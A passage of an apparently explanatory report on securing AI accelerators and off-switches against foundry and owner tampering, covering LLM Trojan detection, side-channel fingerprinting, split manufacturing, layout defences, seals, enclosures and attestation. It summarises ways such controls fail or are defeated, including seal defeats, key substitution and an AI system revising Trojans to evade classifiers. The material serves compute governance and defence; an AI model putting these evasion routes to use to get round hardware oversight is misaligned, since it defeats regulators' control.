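However, about 80 per cent of the designs in the data contained Trojans, which makes false alarms look rare. The published scores imply that TrojanLoC wrongly flagged roughly 4 per cent of clean designs. If only one purchased block in 1,000 were altered, a buyer would investigate about 40 clean blocks for each altered one. The team also made four altered versions of each clean design and says only that it split the data 80 to 20 between training and test sets. If versions of the same design were in both sets, the score may be too high for the reason that Xiao, Xu and colleagues identified.

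Smaller experiments also produced high scores. In *TrojanWhisper*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found every Trojan in a basic test with no false alarms. When the researchers reworded the code, Gemini's score stayed perfect, while GPT-4o found only about 86 per cent of the Trojans, again with no false alarms. Llama 3.1 found the same share, but a third of its alarms were false. TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* describes a similar system, PEARL, which used models from the same period.

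These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can now do. A stronger model may be able to find a function that an unfamiliar design doesn't need. But attackers can use AI too. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes a system that kept revising its Trojans against a set of classifiers until 83 per cent escaped detection. That figure does not apply directly to language models, but it shows why a detector that scores well on a fixed set of Trojans may do worse once attackers adapt.

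A more convincing test would have one team hide Trojans in a large commercial design and another look for them without knowing what kinds to expect. IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* used this setup in May 2026, with AI on both sides, but again with small benchmark circuits.

### Fingerprinting a finished chip

Even if the design is checked perfectly, the foundry can change the chip afterwards. An inspector can look for such changes electrically, without opening the chip, by measuring its power use, its weak electromagnetic radiation and the time it takes to produce each result. Added circuits can slightly change all three.

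Agrawal and colleagues (2007) proposed using these measurements as a fingerprint. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. The inspector picks a few chips from the batch, runs a fixed set of inputs on them and records their power use or other emissions.
2. The recordings show what is typical and how much the chips normally differ from one another.
3. A laboratory takes those chips apart to confirm that they match the design.
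4. The inspector runs the same inputs on the remaining chips and rejects any whose measurements fall outside the normal range.

This method has the advantage of destroying only the first few chips, while the inspector can test every chip that will go into the data centre. In simulations, it found Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. Agrawal and colleagues warned that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how companies design chips. An accelerator has 80 billion transistors, so a Trojan one ten-thousandth of that size would have 8 million, enough for about 200 of Petrie's signature-checking circuits.

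### A small signal on a large chip

Suppose an accelerator draws 500 watts on average, and power use varies between unmodified chips with a standard deviation of 10 watts. A foundry adds a circuit of 40,000 transistors to a chip that has 80 billion. If the circuit uses power in proportion to its size, it adds 0.25 milliwatts, or 1/40,000 of the standard deviation.

Measuring the same chip repeatedly averages out noise in the measuring equipment but not the variation between chips, because a clean chip that draws 10 watts more than average will do so every time. The inspector could compare the average power draw of many altered chips with that of many clean ones, but each group would need about 29 billion chips for the difference to be three times its standard error.

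Measuring a smaller area makes the added circuit much easier to detect. One ten-thousandth of the chip draws about 50 milliwatts. If normal variation is still 2 per cent, it amounts to 1 milliwatt, and the added circuit's 0.25 milliwatts is a quarter of that variation instead of one part in 40,000. This is why researchers put probes close to the chip or build sensors into it.

Inspectors can also measure the delay along individual paths through the circuit, because a change that is tiny compared with the whole chip may be large compared with a single path. *LASCA* (2020) takes this approach, partly because only a large Trojan noticeably changes a chip's power use.

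The example assumes that the added circuit is running, which makes it easier to detect. A dormant circuit may draw much less, and replacing one cell with another may add no circuitry at all.

### The missing trusted reference

Fingerprinting requires a chip that the inspector knows is clean. If the foundry altered every chip in the run, they will all have similar fingerprints, and comparing them with one another will not reveal the alteration.

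Agrawal and colleagues take the reference chips apart to check that they are clean, so the fingerprint is only as reliable as the images. If the foundry has swapped cells that look identical under the microscope, the laboratory will approve the altered chips and use their measurements to define what is normal. A trusted foundry can't easily supply the reference chips instead because, according to *LASCA*, manufacturing processes differ too much for a clean chip from one foundry to serve as the standard for another's.

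A simulation can also predict the measurements, but this assumes that the design and the simulation are both correct. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) points out that even with clean chips, the normal differences between them may defeat a direct comparison.

Buyers of off-the-shelf chips are in a worse position. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) consider most detection methods inapplicable for these buyers in *COVERT*, because they have neither the design nor a trusted reference. A regulator might be able to demand an accelerator's design from its maker, but a country that imports the chips may not.

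### Results on real chips

Researchers have responded by building sensors into the chip and by looking for signs of a Trojan without needing a clean chip for comparison. Wang, Panoff and colleagues (2024) did both in *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization*, using a manufactured 65-nanometre test chip. It contained an AES encryption circuit, four Trojans and a grid of wires above them that could act as magnetic sensors of different sizes and positions.

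The sensors detected and located all four Trojans within 10 milliseconds, using fewer than ten measurements. When they picked up the chip's normal activity, the signal voltage was about 110 times the noise voltage, compared with about 5 times for an external probe. The sensors' switches took up 5 per cent of the chip's area.

This is strong evidence that nearby sensors work better, but the Trojans were large. The smallest used 329 of the chip's 28,806 standard cells, or 1.1 per cent. The same share of an 80-billion-transistor accelerator would be about 900 million transistors, more than twice as many as in all 10,000 of Petrie's off-switch blocks. The method also detects a Trojan only once it is active. That could still help against a leak that lasts for months, but it may be too late for an off-switch that fails once, when the regulator needs it.

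The foundry also makes the sensors. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that a manufacturer could alter any added detection circuit so that it doesn't respond. Wang and colleagues argue that tampering with their sensors would be difficult, and that an inspector could check them fairly easily because they are in the chip's top two metal layers.

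Pintur tested sensors that can detect a Trojan even when it is inactive. The sensors are small oscillating circuits spread across the chip, and their speed depends partly on what is around them. On 28-nanometre devices, a statistical test separated all the clean devices from those with a benchmark Trojan. This is encouraging because the Bochum team's images became less reliable at 28 nanometres. But the test covered only one kind of Trojan, and the method still compares each device with a reference.

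Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, tried to detect Trojans without a reference. They recorded electromagnetic emissions from an FPGA running AES and analysed them over time windows of different lengths. A Trojan-free circuit goes through different phases of work, so its pattern should change with window length, while an always-on Trojan should leave a steadier pattern. Both Trojans they tested did, and one had only 101 gates.

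The researchers acknowledge that the measurements are sensitive to noise and probe position. They also ran the clean and altered circuits on a single FPGA board, which avoided most of the variation between chips, the main obstacle in the 500-watt example. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), the same researchers distinguished clean AES circuits from ones with four other Trojans, but only after activating the Trojans.

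Accelerators pose a further problem because they combine several pieces of silicon in one package. *ChipletQuake* (2025) used one piece of a multi-part FPGA to sense the electrical properties of its neighbour, and distinguished an AES circuit with a Trojan from one without. It too compared the measurements with recordings from a clean circuit.

Nearly all of these experiments used AES circuits that would take up a tiny part of an accelerator, so their results are more relevant to a separate, simple chip that only checks licences. If such a chip had 40,000 transistors, the sensitivity that Agrawal and colleagues reported from simulations would correspond to detecting an added circuit of 4 to 40 transistors. An inspector would still need a clean chip for comparison, but imaging could confirm that a chip is clean much more easily when its circuit is this small.

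## Experiments on split manufacturing and protective layouts

Inspections and electrical tests check for alterations after the foundry has made the chip. A designer can also try to prevent alterations by withholding part of the design from the foundry or by leaving no room in the layout for extra circuits.

### Making one chip in two factories

A foundry builds a chip from the bottom up, making the transistors first and then about ten layers of metal wiring. The lowest wires are very thin and mostly connect neighbouring cells. The upper ones are thicker, and the top layers mainly distribute power. Split manufacturing divides this work between two companies:

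1. The designer finishes the whole layout and cuts it horizontally into a lower and an upper part.
2. An advanced foundry that the designer does not trust receives only the lower part, and makes the transistors and the lower wiring.
3. A trusted foundry receives the unfinished wafers, lines up its equipment with the wires already there, and adds the upper wiring.

The untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wires, which are the hardest parts to make, so the trusted foundry can be older and cheaper.

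The untrusted foundry can see every standard cell but not all the connections between them. It might recognise a row of one-bit storage circuits without knowing whether they hold a usage allowance or part of a picture, so a foundry that wanted to disable an off-switch would have trouble finding which circuits to alter. It also couldn't sell extra copies of the chip, because they would lack the upper wiring. But hiding the connections doesn't prevent sabotage that requires no knowledge of the circuit, such as making every transistor wear out early, and it doesn't help if the original design contains a Trojan.

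Perez and Pagliarini trace split manufacturing to a white paper that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford wrote around 2006 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. IARPA, the equivalent agency for US intelligence, later took up the idea in its Trusted Integrated Chips programme, which guided much of the research. In *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017), Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues instead credit IARPA with proposing it.

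Researchers have since made working chips this way. In the demonstrations that Perez and Pagliarini summarise, almost none of the chips were faulty, and splitting reduced performance by about 5 per cent. In one demonstration, GlobalFoundries in Singapore acted as the untrusted foundry and IBM's Burlington factory as the trusted one. The researchers made a small memory and a signal converter at 130 nanometres and measured ten chips. The split memory ran at the same clock speed as a conventional one made entirely in Singapore.

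These results are good evidence that two factories can make a working chip together, but weak evidence about mass production. Even if a process ruined a quarter of its chips, ten chips in a row would all work about 6 per cent of the time. Perez and Pagliarini say that measuring the losses properly will require manufacturing split chips in large numbers.

### How much the foundry can work out

The untrusted foundry may be able to infer the missing connections from the part of the layout it has. Design software arranges cells for speed and compactness rather than secrecy, so the arrangement leaves clues about the connections. Researchers have tested this by hiding the upper wiring of a known circuit and trying to reconstruct it. Their results range from nearly complete success to nearly complete failure.

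| Test circuit | Logic gates | Year of study | Hidden connections recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| c17 | 6 | 2013 | 100% |
| c7552, laid out in separate blocks | 3,513 | 2013 | 94% |
| c7552, laid out as a whole, 2013 method | 3,513 | 2018 | 42% |
| c7552, laid out as a whole, newer method | 3,513 | 2018 | 93% |
| b18, newer method | 94,249 | 2018 | 17% |
| superblue1 | about 847,000 | 2016 | 5.5% at best |

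Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. A larger circuit has more unconnected wire ends, and each could connect to more others. The early studies that concluded split manufacturing was insecure used tiny circuits collected in the 1980s to compare test software.

The results also depend on the researchers' assumptions. The 2013 method recovered 94 per cent of the connections in c7552 when the designers had divided the circuit into blocks, but only 42 per cent when they had not. A machine-learning study needed complete layouts as training examples, which a foundry might not have if it has only seen lower halves.

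Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Two studies from 2019 reported a perfect score on b18, compared with 17 per cent in the table. They measured whether the reconstructed circuit behaved like the original, not whether each connection was the same. For superblue1, one method identified less than 1 per cent of the connections outright but put the right answer on a shortlist 82 per cent of the time, so the low score considerably understates what a foundry would learn.

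The height of the cut is the other main factor. A lower cut hides more connections but requires the trusted foundry to make finer wires. According to Sengupta and colleagues, cutting just above the lowest wiring layer would require a state-of-the-art trusted foundry, and a designer with access to one would have little need for the untrusted foundry.

Sengupta and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how much a layout gives away without trying every possible attack. Let X be whether two cells are connected, and D a feature of those cells that the foundry can see. The leak is

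I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the connection beforehand, in bits, and H(X | D) is what remains after the foundry has seen D. If the result is zero, that feature reveals nothing about the hidden wiring. In c7552, the number of connections that an attack recovered fell roughly in line with this measure.

Designers can reduce the leak by arranging the cells less predictably. Placing them at random works best but can increase overheads such as power use and wire length by up to 600 per cent. Sengupta and colleagues found arrangements with lower overheads that reduced an attack's success rate by a factor of 5.3 on average with the lowest cut, but only 1.7 with a cut two layers higher. Another group, whose work Perez and Pagliarini describe, moved selected wires of c7552 above the cut. The share of connections recovered fell from 97.8 per cent to zero, while area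 increased by 16.7 per cent and power use by 9.3 per cent. The result is impressive, but c7552 is a small circuit and the defence was tested against the kind of attack it was designed to stop.

An accelerator with 20 billion gates is more than 20,000 times larger than superblue1, which should favour the designer. But a regulator who knows what percentage of the design the foundry understood still doesn't know whether that includes the off-switch. Perez and Pagliarini note that if a design repeats the same block many times, working out one copy might reveal the others. Petrie's off-switch would repeat its block thousands of times.

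### When the foundry already has the design

Split manufacturing protects a chip only while the upper wiring stays secret. Perez and Pagliarini consider the protection completely lost if someone gives the foundry the full list of gates and connections. An employee of the designer could leak the list, or an intruder could steal it from the designer's computers.

Split manufacturing is a poor match for the flexHEG guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design, which would give the foundry the information that splitting is supposed to hide.

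One variant is meant to protect the chip even if the full design leaks to the foundry. The designer hides enough wires that every gate in the lower part looks the same as at least k − 1 others. The foundry would then know that a particular gate exists but not which of k candidates it is. In one small circuit, researchers reached k = 48, so a guess would be right about 2 per cent of the time. This required moving every wire above the cut, which increased the total wire length by 477 per cent. They did not test the result against an attempt to identify the gates.

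Even without a leak, the foundry would know that there was an off-switch to look for if the law required one in every accelerator.

### Could a foundry split an AI accelerator?

The two foundries would need compatible processes. A vertical connection from the upper part has to land on a wire in the lower part, with some margin for error. In the simplest version of the rule, the lower wire must be at least as wide as the connection plus a margin on each side:

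wire width ≥ connection width + 2 × margin.

If the trusted foundry's narrowest connection were 70 nanometres wide and needed a margin of 15 nanometres on each side, the lower wire would have to be at least 100 nanometres wide. The lowest wires on an advanced chip are much narrower than that, so the designer would have to cut higher up, where fewer connections remain to hide. Perez and Pagliarini add that the rules for modern processes are more complicated than this formula.

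Memory is a further obstacle, and accelerators contain a lot of it. Standard cells typically use two wiring layers, but memory blocks use four or five, so a cut below the fifth layer would slice through them and require a redesign. Designers sometimes license blocks without receiving the full layout, and Perez and Pagliarini do not expect vendors to offer versions that can be split. A foundry may still recognise a redesigned memory easily because its structure is so regular.

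Production volume is probably a smaller problem than compatibility. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds at most 88 chips of 800 square millimetres, so a million accelerators would need at least 11,000 wafers. A large factory processes about 40,000 a month. But the trusted foundry would have to be large, and every misaligned wafer would waste the first foundry's expensive work. *SAFE-SiP* (2025), a proposal for authenticating chips in shared packages, lists both the reliance on trusted foundries and the difficulty of aligning wafers as drawbacks of splitting.

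The largest obstacle may be commercial. Leading foundries compete to make the best transistors and rarely cooperate. An alliance between IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries might have helped, but it no longer exists. Splitting the manufacture of a whole accelerator between foundries therefore looks unrealistic for now. A separate licence-checking chip would not need to be split, because a trusted foundry with old equipment could make all of it.

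### Chiplets on a trusted base

An accelerator's package contains separate pieces of silicon, called chiplets, and a silicon layer that carries the wiring between them, called an interposer. Splitting manufacturing between the chiplets and the interposer is more practical than splitting a single chip, because different factories can already make them separately. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) propose that a trusted foundry make the interposer. The interposer can be made with a 65- or 90-nanometre process, so they consider it realistic for a country to have a trusted domestic factory make it.

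The foundries that make the chiplets would then not see how the pieces connect. But each would still see all of its own chiplet, so an off-switch inside the accelerator chiplet would be as exposed as before.

Williams and colleagues would therefore put security circuits in the interposer as well. Whenever a chiplet sends a request to read or write memory, a monitor in the interposer checks the sender and the address against a set of rules, and blocks the request unless the rules explicitly permit it. A malicious chiplet can't impersonate another, because the trusted interposer supplies the sender's identity.

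Earlier work by some of the same researchers tested part of this monitoring in a general-purpose 64-core processor design. It slowed programs by about 4 per cent on average, and by more when they generated heavy traffic between the chiplets. Total power use was 3.2 per cent lower than in an unprotected design, mainly because the interposer also took over other functions. An accelerator moves far more data to and from memory, so the slowdown could be larger.

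The interposer in Williams and colleagues' design seems a promising place for an off-switch, although they do not discuss one. If the interposer checked licences, it could cut an unlicensed accelerator off from its memory, and the foundry that made the accelerator would have no access to the switch. This arrangement resembles flexHEG. The regulator would still have to trust the packaging firm, which could fit a different interposer.

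The idea is still some way from use in AI hardware. Williams and colleagues say that nearly all current chiplet packages contain chiplets from only one designer and one manufacturer. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, which shares several authors with their paper, calls the weaknesses of accelerators that combine chiplets from several vendors "a critical and unaddressed security gap".

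Stacking chips on top of one another would give designers still more ways to divide a design between factories. In a flat chip, they can hide only the upper wiring, as *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) points out.

### Layouts with no room to spare

If a designer has to give the foundry the whole layout, the remaining option is to make the layout hard to alter. Cells usually fill only 60 to 80 per cent of the available positions on a chip, because the wiring needs room. A foundry can put extra circuits in the gaps. Packing the cells more tightly leaves less space for these circuits but makes the chip harder to design.

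Trippel and colleagues built software that measures how well a layout resists additions. It looks at the size of the gaps, how exposed the security-critical wires are, and how far the gaps are from those wires. For exposure, it calculates how much of each critical wire's surface other components cover. A wire has six sides, four facing its own layer and two facing the layers above and below, so

coverage = ⅔ × (share covered within the layer) + ⅓ × (share covered above and below).

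If neighbouring components cover 90 per cent of the sides within the layer and 60 per cent of the top and bottom, the coverage is 80 per cent.

They applied the software to more than 60 layouts of three circuits at 45 nanometres, using four published Trojans. Tighter packing helped, but none of the existing defences ruled out every way to add a Trojan. Some had little effect, and the better ones still left tens to thousands of possible ways. The count measures opportunities for attack, and a foundry would still have to make one of them work.

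Later methods produce denser layouts with less overhead. Eslami, Johara and colleagues (2025) write in *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* that no commercial layout software takes security into account. Their scripts make such software shift cells in small steps into the larger gaps. On a standard set of 12 test circuits, the scripts achieved some of the best published security scores with negligible effects on speed, power and area. But a gap counts as dangerous in that scoring only if it has at least 20 empty positions in a row, which assumes that a foundry won't move the existing cells.

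### The 7-nanometre contest

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, December 2024) describes a contest that tested that assumption. Four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to protect the layouts of six encryption and hashing circuits. Three experts then tried to add Trojans. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080.

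Both sides used professional design software and a 7-nanometre design kit intended for research. The smallest circuit had 9,708 cells, about as many as the licence-checking circuit in one of Petrie's off-switch blocks. The attackers prepared 36 Trojans that would leak data, cause errors or waste power. Each added less than 0.5 per cent to the number of cells. The defenders did not know in advance which kinds of Trojan to expect.

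The organisers required the defenders' protected layouts to work exactly like the originals and meet every timing and manufacturing requirement. The teams also could not simply fill the gaps with cells that do nothing. About half of their submissions failed the checks.

In the best layouts, cells filled up to 94.6 per cent of the positions. All the teams made the attackers' job harder, usually without making the circuits slower or larger. The winning team removed every large gap from a circuit that had started out only about half full, but the attackers still added a Trojan to it without breaking any manufacturing rules. No team kept all the intended Trojans out of any of the six circuits.

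That success was unusual during the contest itself. The attackers could force every Trojan into every protected layout, but the resulting design nearly always broke a timing or manufacturing rule and might have been impossible to produce. Against the top three teams, only 1 of 108 attempts was free of violations.

After the contest, the attackers improved their methods while the defenders' layouts stayed the same. With the improved methods, 18 of the 108 attempts were free of violations without any manual work. The attackers also tried repairing some of the others by hand and estimated, partly from these trial repairs, that 84 per cent of the attempts, or about 91, could succeed. This is a serious result for defenders, because a foundry can take its time studying a layout that the designer can no longer change.

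The contest did not cover inspection after manufacture. The attackers made no attempt to hide the Trojans from it, and Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the finished chips might have exposed them. The Trojans added cells, a kind of change that the Bochum team found every time, though only at 28 nanometres and above. A dense layout may therefore be more useful combined with inspection than on its own.

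### Guard wires around the critical connections

A designer who can protect the few wires that a Trojan would need to reach doesn't have to fill the whole chip. In *T-TER* (2019), Trippel, Shin and colleagues surround those wires with guard wires, so that nothing else can connect to them. If the foundry cuts or moves a guard wire to get past it, the guard wire's electrical properties change, which a tester can detect by sending a pulse down the wire and timing the reflections.

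The researchers tested this on 45-nanometre layouts of a processor, an encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit. For each layout, the designer marked the critical signals, such as the 128 bits of an encryption key, and software then marked the wires that feed into them. Guard wires covered the entire surface of all the marked wires, with an overhead of about 1 per cent. Filling 95 per cent of the empty cell positions instead of adding guard wires left some attacks possible.

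This seems well suited to an off-switch, which depends on a few signals such as "signature valid" and "allowance used up". But the 100 per cent applies only to wires the designer chose to protect, and the score wouldn't reflect a necessary wire that the designer left out.

T-TER also assumes that the foundry adds circuits, because Trippel and colleagues knew of no well-hidden Trojan that an attacker could control and that worked by replacing existing circuits. Dorschel and colleagues' study of look-alike cells has since made that assumption less safe, because replacing a cell may require no new wire. T-TER further assumes that the foundry must finish its changes within the normal production schedule, which Trippel and colleagues put at about three months in their work on measuring coverage. A foundry that makes the same accelerator for several years has much longer to prepare.

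### Locking the circuit with a key

Logic locking hides a circuit's function even though the foundry has the complete layout. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key, and the circuit gives correct results only with the right key. A trusted party loads the key into protected memory after manufacture, so the foundry makes the chip without fully knowing what it does.

*TroMUX*, the scheme in *Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (2022), combined locking with tight packing. This reduced the number of empty cell positions by 90.3 per cent on average but increased power use by 18.5 per cent. The same increase would be more than 90 watts for an entire accelerator that draws 500 watts, but it would hardly matter for a small licence-checking circuit.

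A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try, but researchers have repeatedly worked out parts of keys from the structure of locked circuits. In *TroLLoc*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a newer scheme against four such attacks and against attempts to add actual Trojans. They report that it hindered both, with reasonable overheads.

Wang and colleagues assume in their tests that the foundry has no working chip to compare with its locked layout. This is reasonable for the first production run, but once accelerators are on sale, the foundry could buy one before making the next batch. The researchers describe attacks that use a working chip as a separate threat that they did not need to consider.

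Locking also requires memory that keeps the key secret from anyone who has the chip. Eslami and colleagues warn that such memory is hard to obtain and adds cost and complexity. Someone also has to load the key, so a designer who uses locking to guard against the foundry has to trust whoever handles the keys. If those keys leaked before production ended, an off-switch that relies on a locked circuit would no longer protect anyone from the foundry.

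## Seals, enclosures and attestation after the chip leaves the factory

An accelerator that leaves the factory as designed can still be compromised on the way to the data centre or after it arrives. Someone could swap it for another chip, open its enclosure, connect it so that data bypasses the monitoring hardware, or load different firmware. Seals, enclosures and attestation can reveal or prevent some of these changes, but each provides evidence only from a particular moment.

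| Safeguard | When its evidence begins | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident seal | When someone applies it | Nobody has opened the container since |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | When someone closes it and switches on its sensors | Nobody has broken in since without triggering the response |
| Enclosure that generates its own key | When someone registers the key of the closed enclosure | The same enclosure is still intact |
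| Remote attestation | When the manufacturer certifies the device's key | A holder of that key signed the statement |

A seal on a shipping crate, for example, covers the journey, but its evidence ends when somebody opens the crate to install the contents.

### What a seal can show

A seal leaves evidence of tampering for someone to find later, whereas a lock delays an intruder and an alarm summons help. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) explains that seals are often easy to break and work because they are hard to repair.

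The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has used one design of metal seal for more than 45 years. A wire passes through the container's fastening, and a small metal cup encloses the wire's ends. Each cup has an identity number and a random pattern of scratches so inspectors can recognise a counterfeit. To check a seal fully, they have to remove it and send it to headquarters. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) recommends replacing seals periodically, because a seal that stays in place for years gives an intruder years to plan.

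Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 244 seal designs and defeated all of them, which meant getting past the seal and leaving one in place that looked untouched. Half of the designs protected critical, high-security applications, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards. The median time to defeat a seal was 43 seconds. More expensive seals were hardly better, with each extra dollar adding an average of 0.3 seconds. Electronic seals were not much better, partly because inspectors tended to believe the electronic reader even when the seal was visibly damaged.

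These results are two decades old, and they show what a practised attacker can do, not how often seals fail in use. But inspectors may be bad at spotting tampering. In another test, 72 tamper-detection experts did no better than guessing when they examined food and drug packages, some of which an undergraduate had tampered with. Consumer packaging is, however, a poor stand-in for a nuclear seal.

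Johnston reports simple, cheap countermeasures to about 60 per cent of the team's attacks on seals and more complicated ones to another 30 per cent. Many involve changing how people install and check seals, such as giving inspectors a genuine seal for comparison. However, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) found in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* that users almost never made such changes.

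Petrie and Aarne accept that some seals are breakable but think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. A rough calculation supports this, provided that the inspectors' mistakes are independent. Suppose each accelerator has its own seal, and an owner opens 10,000 of them and puts a false seal on each. If inspectors check every seal and recognise only 1 in 1,000 of the false ones, they still have a 99.995 per cent chance of noticing at least one. If the seals are instead on racks of 72 accelerators, the owner has to replace only 139 seals, and the inspectors' chance falls to 13 per cent. If the owner can exploit a weakness in the seal without leaving a visible trace, inspectors will miss every seal that has been tampered with.

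Petrie and Aarne also suggest cameras that record day and night, which most data centres already have. The owner usually controls those cameras, so foreign inspectors would probably need their own.

### Enclosures that react

Johnston attributes the weakness of ordinary seals to the way they store evidence. Even if a seal registers a break-in, the intruder can hide the damage or fit a new seal. He proposes a seal that instead holds a secret and erases it as soon as it detects an opening. This leaves the intruder no damage to hide, and a counterfeit is useless without the secret. The chance of guessing a two-byte secret is 1 in 65,536, and a four-byte secret 1 in 4.3 billion. Inspectors also have to report the secret, which shows that they checked the seal.

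Tamper-responsive enclosures apply the same principle to computers, usually with a cryptographic key as the secret. In one common design, a fine wire mesh surrounds the device, and a circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance. Cutting or moving the mesh changes the measurement. Other sensors watch for unusual temperatures, voltages, light or radiation, and a battery keeps them running when the device has no external power. An enclosure around a single chip could therefore start protecting it early in the supply chain, including during shipping.

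The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. Erasing the keys is enough to keep data secret, but an owner who wants to remove an off-switch may not care about the keys. The fuses proposed for flexHEG would permanently disable the accelerator, but the designer has to build them into the chip. For existing accelerators, Petrie and Aarne suggest a bank of capacitors that could send a destructive voltage through the chip. Each accelerator could also send a regular "all OK" signal, and inspectors would investigate any that stopped sending it.

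The main evidence about such enclosures comes from FIPS 140, a US government standard with four levels of physical security for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. Level 1 requires only ordinary production-quality parts, and Level 2 also requires that tampering leave visible signs. At Level 3, the device must also erase its secrets if someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires it to detect penetration from any direction and to withstand or respond to abnormal temperatures and voltages.

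In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the Level 4 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM device, the 4758, through a flaw in its software rather than its enclosure.

The lack of published breaks is only mildly reassuring, because the makers reveal little about how their enclosures work, which makes them harder to study, and a government that found a way in would have good reason to keep it secret. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise even the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device. If it were $10,000, unlocking 10,000 accelerators would cost $100 million, which a government might consider good value. At $1 million each, the total would be $10 billion, and buying or making unrestricted chips might be cheaper.

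### Keys that come from the enclosure itself

An enclosure can also generate the secret from its own physical properties. No two pieces of mesh are exactly alike, and a circuit can turn the tiny electrical differences between them into a key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF, because nobody can manufacture a second object with the same variations.

The device measures the enclosure again whenever it needs the key. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurements change, so the device derives the wrong key and can't sign attestations or decrypt its data. The enclosure needs no battery, because there is no stored key to erase when the power is off.

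Generating the key from the PUF may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a PUF may be too slow to stop an attack on a running device. The key also exists as ordinary data in the device's circuits while the device is using it. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing those circuits where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF.

Losing the key doesn't necessarily stop the accelerator either. The manufacturer could ensure that it does by encrypting something the accelerator can't work without, such as its firmware. But if the same firmware works on every chip, one employee who leaked an unencrypted copy could undo this protection for all of them.

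Heat and ageing also alter electrical properties slightly, so the device has to correct small changes in the measurements and treat larger ones as tampering. Tolerating more change makes a genuine enclosure less likely to lose its key, but makes the device more likely to miss a careful intrusion.

### How a device gets its key

Most devices keep a fixed key instead of deriving one from an enclosure. The details vary, but the usual procedure is as follows:

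1. The chip generates a private key and a matching public key, or a machine at the factory generates them and writes the private key into the chip's protected memory.
2. The factory records the public key with the chip's identity number.
3. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that this public key belongs to a genuine device of a particular model. It uses its own private signing key, which it should keep in a well-protected machine.
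4. During attestation, the device sends this certificate along with its signed statement. The verifier checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key before relying on the device's own.

The verifier checks only the numbers it receives, so another device with a copy of the chip's private key can pass as that chip. The other device could be an accelerator without an off-switch, or an ordinary computer programmed to send the expected measurements.

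An attacker can get the same result by substituting a key, without copying anything. If a dishonest employee can get the factory to certify a key from elsewhere, the certificate will describe a genuine accelerator, but the key may belong to a device that has none of the accelerator's protections. A stolen manufacturer's signing key is worse, because the thief could certify any number of fake devices.

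Flashbots prefer to let each chip generate its own key. This makes the key harder to copy but doesn't prevent substitution, because the factory still decides which public keys to certify.

A list of approved devices can limit the damage. Nvidia already lets data centres without an internet connection check attestations against a local list. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party observing production publish its own list of device keys so that outsiders can compare them. Comparing the lists would expose a key that one party had secretly added, but not a copy of an approved key, because the copy matches the original's entry.

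### When the owner has the machine

Attestation is part of confidential computing, which aims to keep a customer's data secret from whoever runs the computer. Nvidia's H100 can encrypt the data travelling between it and the server's main processor, and both chips contain keys that can sign a record of the software each has loaded. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim in 2025 that its system was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

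Nvidia's system also relies on a protected environment in the main processor, which Intel or AMD typically supplies. SecurityWeek reported that researchers had demonstrated a physical attack on the latest of these environments and used it to break the attestation of Nvidia's accelerators.

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks were outside the product's scope. Intel also said that physical attacks fell outside its threat model. These responses are reasonable for a product aimed at cloud customers, but a regulator whose most likely opponent owns the building where the chips run would need a separate physical defence. For some of AMD's older programmable chips, the company's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) suggests that customers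 at higher risk of physical attack consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

Even a genuine device with a secure key can appear safer than it is if its firmware has changed. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that a routine AMD firmware update had switched off memory encryption on consumer Ryzen processors without notice. Users could still turn the setting on, but it did nothing. AMD had never formally advertised the feature on those chips. A few days later, the company promised to restore it in July (Roach, 2026, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*).

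The case shows how a manufacturer can remove a protection after sale without altering the silicon, although nobody had attacked these processors and the feature was not a control on AI. Attestation could show a regulator that the firmware had changed, but not whether an off-switch still worked, so somebody would have to test each new version before the regulator accepted it.

Petrie and Aarne also point out that attestation, like verifiable computation, doesn't prevent the owner from running something else with no monitoring at all.

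### AMD's protection for the back of the chip

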